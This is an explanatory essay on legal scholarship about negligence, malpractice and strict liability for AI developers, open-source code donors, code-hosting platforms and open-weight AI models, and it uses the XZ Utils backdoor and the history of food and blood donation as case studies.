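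The argument is stronger for a system that sorts X-rays than for a chatbot. Open questions often have no single correct answer to check a chatbot's response against, and Choi admits that generated output is much harder to test. A smooth function can also change steeply. Attackers have fooled image recognition systems with changes too small for a person to notice, and models often do worse in the real world than in tests.

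On the first condition, then, Choi finds AI modelers a closer case than programmers, though for now he still leans toward treating their work as a matter of professional judgment. For the second condition, he sorts the harms from AI by whether anyone intended them and by whether the system was wrong or reproduced a harmful pattern all too well:

| | The system is wrong | The system repeats a harmful pattern |
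|---|---|---|
| Accident | Self-driving collisions | Recommendation algorithms |
| Intent | Deepfake pornography | Discriminatory profiling |
| Foreseeable misuse | Adversarial attacks | Plagiarism |

He concludes that even competent modelers will cause harm. The accidents support this best, since modelers can avoid the harm from a deepfake app by choosing not to build one. The right-hand column poses a problem for the customary care standard. If every company trains its hiring model on records that favor men, a company that does the same has followed custom, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

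### The comparison with early aviation

Choi thought AI did not meet the third condition at the time, because most AI services improved on things people already had and few people would have noticed if those services had disappeared. He also asked why courts should trust AI experts to govern themselves when some of the best known were warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

His model is the law's treatment of early aviation. In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as "ultrahazardous", which meant strict liability. Its reasons were that pilots could not control planes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, that an out-of-control plane could do serious harm, and that flying was not yet "either a common or an essential means of transportation". Choi notes that these reasons match the three parts of his test. Flying involved uncertainty and serious risk, but society did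 not yet depend on it.

The comparison with aviation supports strict liability for a new technology better than it supports Choi's prediction about what comes next. Courts stopped holding airlines strictly liable as flying became safer and more predictable. Choi counts pilots as nonprofessionals, so aviation is not an example of a dangerous activity that became a profession because people could not do without it.

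Choi concludes that strict liability is the most appropriate rule for AI in the immediate future, but that courts should move away from it as AI becomes part of ordinary life. They should then apply ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on baseline standards, and the malpractice standard to the parts of the work that require judgment because experts cannot agree.

The premise behind the first stage has quickly become outdated. In 2024 Choi wrote that deep learning was only beginning to be widely used, and he cited a 2019 estimate that the world might have as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists. More than a billion people now use AI. Ramakrishnan describes AI models working as programmers, research assistants and customer service representatives, and quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found AI "reaching more people than ever".

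AI is clearly common, but usage figures don't measure whether it is essential. Choi compares it with medicine, law and conventional software, whose loss would cause people acute hardship. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails would manage without it, but a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI might not. Choi wants courts to separate vital services from "merely profitable" ones, and they would probably have to do that one use at a time. By his test, the argument for strict liability for all uses of AI is weaker than it was in 2024.

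### The turn to negligence

In a September 2024 Lawfare primer, Choi argued for negligence claims against AI developers. He wants courts to examine the people who design, train and test a system, because he thinks rules about the technology let those people distance themselves from the harm. He writes that strict liability can make companies use what they know about preventing accidents, but that it merely penalizes them when they don't know how to prevent accidents at a reasonable cost.

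Under the reasonable care standard, courts would expect the same of an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert. Both would have to know the techniques a reasonable AI modeler knows, which might mean the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, though neither would have to keep up with the latest research. Someone who cleans training data might only have to know as much as a high school or college graduate. Choi also gives little weight to the defense that a model was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee its behavior. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

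The primer is hard to reconcile fully with *AI Malpractice*. They agree about the longer term, since the primer calls customary care "arguably" a better fit for AI while practices are changing so fast. But the article recommends strict liability for now, while the primer says that "fault should be the default" and attributes support for strict liability to critics who think AI is not ready for public release. The primer also doesn't discuss whether AI is essential, which was the article's main reason for strict liability. Choi seems at least to have changed his emphasis, since the primer recommends negligence rather than only explaining which claims people can already bring.

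The primer cited a California bill, SB 1047, as a step in the right direction. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, three days after the primer came out. Choi had already pointed out that courts could hear negligence claims without the bill.

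In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and products liability claims against a chatbot company she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. That August, the parents of another teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California. Plaintiffs in these cases tend to make both kinds of claim, so a judge can let a lawsuit proceed without deciding which one suits AI better.

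### Should the law defer to AI developers at all?

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, praised *AI Malpractice* in a review for Jotwell and agreed that strict liability is the better rule for now. But she showed how much AI companies could gain from customary care. In March 2023, OpenAI described many of the ways its technology could cause harm and what it was doing about them. A jury applying reasonable care could decide that those efforts were too weak, or that OpenAI should not have released the technology so widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could reply that it did more than most of its competitors. The industry had few norms for responsible release, so they would have been easy to meet.

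Crootof objects that the test depends on vague words. Choi doesn't say when uncertainty becomes "substantial", when harm becomes "serious" or when a service becomes "essential". Vague words are normal in negligence law, but juries usually apply them to one case at a time. A judge chooses the standard of care, and that choice can bind later courts long after the technology has changed. The history of architects and engineers suggests that courts can take professional status away, though slowly.

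She also asks whether courts must choose a single standard for all AI work, since they hold even medical workers to ordinary care for some mistakes, such as filling a prescription with the wrong drug. Choi partly anticipates this question by proposing that, in the long run, courts apply the malpractice standard only where experts disagree. A court could defer to a developer's choice of network design but let a jury decide whether the developer should have noticed that half the labels were wrong.

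Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School thinks Choi doesn't go far enough. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she would require anyone who builds commercial AI products to hold a license, which they could lose for bad work. She begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals were already using some of them, but one review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest scans found none fit for clinical use.

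Sharma thinks a new standard of care will not change how engineers work unless they also have their own institutions and a culture of responsibility. Choi hesitates to call AI developers professionals partly because their field is young and has few agreed standards. Sharma sees these as reasons to organize them, so that they have to agree on standards. Choi doubts that licensing is necessary, though he accepts that it would screen out unqualified people. He also notes the concern that it could shrink the workforce and make a country less competitive.

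Unlike customary care alone, a license might give an engineer some standing to refuse an employer's order to ship a dangerous product. But both proposals depend on human engineers making the important decisions. As AI models take over more of the programming, it will be harder to say whose professional judgment a court is deferring to.

Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would defer to developers much less. He proposes a malfunction rule, which would apply if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people were entitled to expect. The injured person could then take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. Under customary care, the same person would usually need an expert even to begin the case.

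The malfunction rule also conflicts with *Crashworthy Code*, where Choi argued that jurors cannot safely infer carelessness from a software error. His argument is convincing for a detector that misses one cyclist in a million, but less so for an AI agent that empties someone's bank account, because preventing this is a basic part of the developer's job. Even then, the rule would only get the case to a jury, and the developer could still show that it had been careful.

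Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough under any standard. He warns that the threat of liability may discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their own models and disclosing what they find. Customary care could make this worse, since a company that investigated no more than its competitors would be following custom. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure companies investigate.

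## Liability for donated code and open AI models

Choi's work on malpractice is mostly about developers who work for pay. But companies build much of their software from open-source code, which volunteers and other companies publish for anyone to use, study and change for free. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) argues that people who donate code should be liable when their carelessness injures someone, and that the websites hosting the code should have duties of their own.

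### A gap in the guidance

In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many federal agencies used. The government responded with recommendations for securing the software supply chain, the series of programmers and companies whose code ends up in a finished product. Choi sorts the recommendations into four boxes:

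| | Vendors of finished software | Maintainers of open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | Lists of components, security by design | Account authentication, automated tools |
| Legal duties | Attestation, inspection of components | Undefined |

Choi found no guidance that would impose liability on contributors to an open-source project or on its maintainers, who run the project and decide which contributions to accept. The omission was deliberate. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy expressly ruled out liability for open-source developers whose code ends up in commercial products. In a 2024 review of writing on software liability, the Atlantic Council found no article that favored extending liability to open-source developers.

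Choi's figures come from two companies that sell tools for managing open-source code, and so have a commercial interest in emphasizing its risks. For its 2024 report on open-source security, Synopsys examined 1,067 codebases (a codebase is all the code for a program). It found open-source code in 96 percent of them and high-risk vulnerabilities in 74 percent, up from 48 percent in 2022. Nearly half contained components that nobody had worked on for two years. Sonatype reported in 2023 that developers were actively maintaining only 11 percent of open-source projects. Synopsys drew its sample from its own auditing business, and many of the neglected projects in Sonatype's count may have few users. Still, the Synopsys figures suggest that companies often rely on unmaintained code.

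Choi thinks it is impractical to make vendors check all of this code themselves. According to Sonatype, the average Java application depends on 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year. The people who maintain a component often know best how it works and how it fails. With physical products, a company that makes a defective part can already be liable even when another company assembles the product.

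One of his examples, Log4Shell, is better evidence against the vendors. This severe flaw in a free logging tool that two volunteers had written became public in December 2021, and attackers were still exploiting it widely more than two years later. But the maintainers had released fixes within days, so the companies that failed to install them were mostly to blame for the later attacks.

### Charity, innovation and free speech

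Choi argues that American tort law has no general exception for gifts. He is responding to the sense that suing over a gift is ungrateful, and to open-source licenses, which warn users that the code comes "as is". Tort law did once have an exception for charities. Massachusetts gave them immunity in 1876 and about forty states eventually did the same, but most abandoned the rule from the 1940s on. Judges had come to think that doing good did not excuse injuring people, and charities could by then buy liability insurance.

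That history is mainly about institutions, and individual volunteers still have some protection. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which Choi mentions only in a footnote, shields volunteers for nonprofits from many claims of ordinary negligence, but not of gross negligence, which is far more serious carelessness. The act might protect a volunteer on a project run by a nonprofit foundation, but probably not someone who maintains a project alone.

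Choi prefers the standards of professional malpractice and gross negligence for donated code, and the "as is" warning would matter less under them. Malpractice claims survive such disclaimers, and most American courts refuse to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence.

The economic objection to liability is that free code is too valuable to put at risk. Choi cites an estimate by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. If lawsuits scared developers away, the programs that depend on their code could fail. In 2016 one programmer disrupted software across the internet by withdrawing 17 lines of JavaScript.

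Choi answers that open source no longer suffers from a shortage of contributions. Early enthusiasts expected that if enough people read the code, someone would find every bug. In practice, more than 60 percent of projects have only one or two maintainers. Newer writers, including Sharma, think projects are short of maintainers' attention, which poor contributions use up. Discouraging some contributions could therefore improve the code. But Choi does not show that liability would discourage careless programmers more than conscientious ones, who may worry more about lawsuits.

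The free speech objection rests on court decisions that treat source code as speech. Choi points out that code also makes machines do things, and that courts have therefore given it only weak protection. He thinks the First Amendment is unlikely to block a negligence claim when running the code injures someone.

Websites that host code have a stronger defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. Choi sees this protection weakening. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents of young men who had died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim was about the app's design rather than anyone's messages. A claim that a site should have scanned the code it hosts for flaws might succeed on the same theory. But Choi acknowledges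 that most courts have applied Section 230 to block claims that a website should have checked users' identities, the first duty he would give code hosts.

### What the law requires of food and blood donors

Food and blood are Choi's main evidence that the law can value a donation and still require care.

Companies that sell contaminated food are strictly liable for the harm it causes. As charitable immunity disappeared, lawmakers worried that businesses would throw food away rather than risk donating it. California passed a law protecting food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. The protection varied by state, but no state gave donors complete immunity. In 1996 Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act, which protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally.

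Blood transfusions could spread hepatitis and later HIV, which blood banks could not always detect. The Illinois Supreme Court applied strict liability in 1970, but most courts refused to, and nearly every state passed a "blood shield" law that barred strict liability but allowed negligence claims. Most courts then applied the malpractice standard.

Choi considers donated blood a closer comparison to open source code than donated food. Food donation laws deal with a surplus, and detailed safety codes make it fairly easy to tell when food is unfit to eat. Open source has plenty of bad code but too few skilled maintainers and no effective safety code. Like blood, software carries risks that testing cannot rule out. In both fields, most of the legal scrutiny falls on the people who handle donations, not on the original donors.

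The last similarity supports liability for hosts and maintainers better than liability for ordinary contributors. Blood donors do not make blood through skilled work and may not know that it is infected, whereas a programmer can at least test the code.

Blood banks also show the risk of judging care by industry custom. Researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s, but the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. A blood bank that ignored the method could say it was doing what other blood banks did. Several courts have since held blood banks to ordinary reasonable care, and others have kept the malpractice standard in name while letting juries find the whole industry's practices inadequate.

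### Donors, code banks and researchers

Choi proposes holding people who donate code to a standard of either professional malpractice or gross negligence. He leans toward malpractice for the reasons he gave in his earlier work, but would accept gross negligence if lawmakers prefer the food model. The gross negligence standard would cover only obviously unacceptable practices.

Choi calls platforms such as GitHub "code banks". He would base their liability mainly on their own safeguards, instead of holding them liable for every mistake their users make. They might have to verify contributors' identities, scan code for known vulnerabilities and generate lists of components. They could also warn users when a project is losing its maintainers, and require critical projects to have more than one maintainer. Choi thinks suing a large platform would often accomplish more than suing scattered individuals,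 because the platform can do these things for many projects at once. Anyone unwilling to provide identification could still publish code on a personal website or a smaller platform.

The third part is a safe harbor for academic exchange. Conferences and journals increasingly encourage researchers to publish their code so that others can check the results, and Choi does not want them to withhold it because it is imperfect. To qualify, they would ideally post it on a research-only platform, where commercial developers are less likely to copy it by accident. He gives the example of TinyImages, a picture collection from MIT that became essential for training image recognition systems. In 2020 its creators discovered troubling flaws and withdrew it.

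A separate platform would also make research code less useful. Many academics post their work on GitHub so that others can build on it, and the stricter version of this safe harbor would make them give up either that audience or their protection from liability.

### Applying the proposal to XZ Utils

Choi begins the article with a nearly successful attack on XZ Utils, a data compression tool found on hundreds of millions of computers. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project and slowly earned Collin's trust. The next year, other accounts, apparently part of the same scheme, pressed Collin to hand over control. In January 2023 he gave Jia Tan the power to change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan released an update containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft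 engineer, noticed unusually slow logins on a test machine and discovered the backdoor before major versions of Linux had distributed the update widely.

Choi does not work out who would have been liable if, for example, an intruder had used the backdoor to shut down hospital equipment, injuring a patient.

The attacker would owe the patient compensation under existing law, because planting a backdoor is intentional wrongdoing. Choi's standards of care would add nothing to that claim. The patient would struggle to find someone to sue, since security researchers suspect that Jia Tan was an invented persona controlled by a hacker group.

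Collin would probably owe nothing under a gross negligence standard, because handing control to Jia Tan after more than a year of apparently useful contributions is hard to call extreme carelessness. Under the malpractice standard, experts would testify about how maintainers normally choose successors. Practices vary widely. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, requires new developers to meet an existing one in person, while JavaScript projects often grant access freely. Collin could probably show that some recognized group of maintainers would have done as he did. A standard of ordinary reasonable care would be riskier for him, because a jury could decide that anyone responsible for such an important program should have met Jia Tan first.

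GitHub, which hosted the project's code, might have had a duty to check Jia Tan's identity. An identity check would have made the attack harder, but a well-funded group could have obtained false papers or recruited someone with real ones. A scan would probably have missed the backdoor because the attacker hid parts of it in files that looked like test data. A rule requiring a second maintainer could have helped the attacker, since Jia Tan was the second maintainer. Even if GitHub had neglected all these duties, the patient would have trouble proving that meeting them would have prevented the injury.

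Choi would also hold commercial vendors to duties at least as strict as donors'. The patient might therefore have a better claim against a company that sold the hospital a system containing XZ Utils, if following customary practice would have revealed the backdoor.

### Would volunteers quit?

Choi's own account of the history of food donation suggests that even a small risk of liability can discourage people. Jessica Cohen, a writer on food donation law whom Choi cites, found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the 1996 law. Yet she reports that Congress passed the law partly because Walmart had refused to donate food for fear of liability. If a company with many lawyers worried about a remote risk, unpaid programmers might too. A lenient standard such as gross negligence would reassure them only if they understood it, and they might still have to pay a lawyer to get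 a weak case dismissed.

Most volunteers could not pay a large award. Choi concedes this but argues that the law should still hold the person who donated the bad code responsible, partly because the prospect of liability could discourage casual work and encourage dedicated maintainers to become more professional. This benefit is small compared with the risk of losing maintainers, especially since code banks would have duties of their own. The rule would have more effect when people contribute as part of their jobs, as many Linux contributors do, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work.

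Choi, who published an article on internet anonymity in 2013, admits that identity checks would also deter some contributors. He would treat contributing to a major platform as a conditional privilege, like driving. But a programmer who writes tools for evading censorship may have good reason to stay anonymous, and tools published on an obscure website would reach fewer of the people who need them.

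Requiring identification also raises a constitutional question. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors to the state. Choi distinguishes the case by arguing that insecure code threatens national security and consumer safety, and that there is "substantial evidence" that identification would deter attacks. The evidence he cites is weak, consisting mainly of platforms' announcements about stronger login requirements and a Google blog post arguing that the maintainers of critical software must not be anonymous. Stronger logins prevent criminals from taking over other people's accounts, but Jia Tan used an account created for the attack.

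The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It exempts volunteers by excluding free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

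Choi cites the exemption as an example of the conventional wisdom that open source needs protection from liability. The exemption conflicts with his proposal less than it might seem to, because the directive concerns liability without fault, which he does not want for code donors either, and leaves each country's negligence law in place. American lawmakers made a similar compromise for blood when they ruled out strict liability but kept liability for negligence.

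### Open AI models

Several AI companies, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that liability for these models should not depend on their openness. Skeptics of the models have mostly disputed whether they qualify as open source, assuming that the label brings immunity. Choi considers this assumption wrong because it relies on the same discredited theory that once protected charities from liability. He accepts that free models bring large public benefits, but he does not think those benefits excuse a lack of due care.

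He presented the essay at two symposiums in early 2025 and released it as a Colorado research paper dated January 1, 2026. His University of Colorado Law School CV lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of Law & Innovation*.

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also think the argument over the label is a mistake, but for a different reason. They reject the division of AI into open and closed because a system has many parts, each of which can be more or less open. These include the computing hardware, training data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and records of how the system performs. If a company published a model's weights but kept its training data secret, outsiders could modify the model but not check what it had learned from.

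The two positions are compatible. Under Choi's rule, a court would not have to decide whether a model was truly open source before hearing a negligence claim. It would still have to decide what precautions the developer could have taken, which depends on which parts of the model were open. For example, Nobel and colleagues note that developers cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or enforce safeguards on them. A developer of open weights therefore has to take most of its precautions before release, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it later.

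They also describe Meta's release of its Llama models as a strategic bet. This makes the comparison with charity less persuasive for large AI companies than for someone like Collin. It supports Choi's view that these companies should not have a charity's immunity, but it also weakens the case for giving them a donor's lenient standard.

Other writers would protect open models more. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt noncommercial, fully open-source AI from liability to encourage its growth, but admits that openness may increase misuse. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with risk. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, some proposed reforms would discourage companies from releasing their most advanced models openly. A negligence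 rule might also have this effect, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. But a complete exemption would leave injured people without a claim even when the developer had skipped an easy safety test.

A fault-based rule for open models is hard to reconcile with Choi's conclusion in *AI Malpractice* that strict liability suits AI for now. If closed models faced strict liability and open ones faced only negligence, openness would determine which standard applied after all, and a company could escape the stricter rule by publishing its weights. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if Choi now favors negligence for AI in general, as his 2024 primer suggests, since the same standard could then apply to every model. His references to "due care" in the essay's abstract fit this reading, but he doesn't mention strict liability there.

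Another solution is to distinguish businesses from volunteers. Choi quotes an older rule from the second Restatement of Torts, under which a manufacturer that gives away a product in the course of business is liable as if it had sold it. The rule is about physical goods, but a court could apply its reasoning to AI. Meta would then face the same standard for a free model as for one it sold, while an unpaid hobbyist might get the more lenient standard for donors.

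Courts could also vary the standard by how people use AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, products liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different applications or kinds of harm. Strict liability could then still apply to some uses of AI, whether the model was open or closed.
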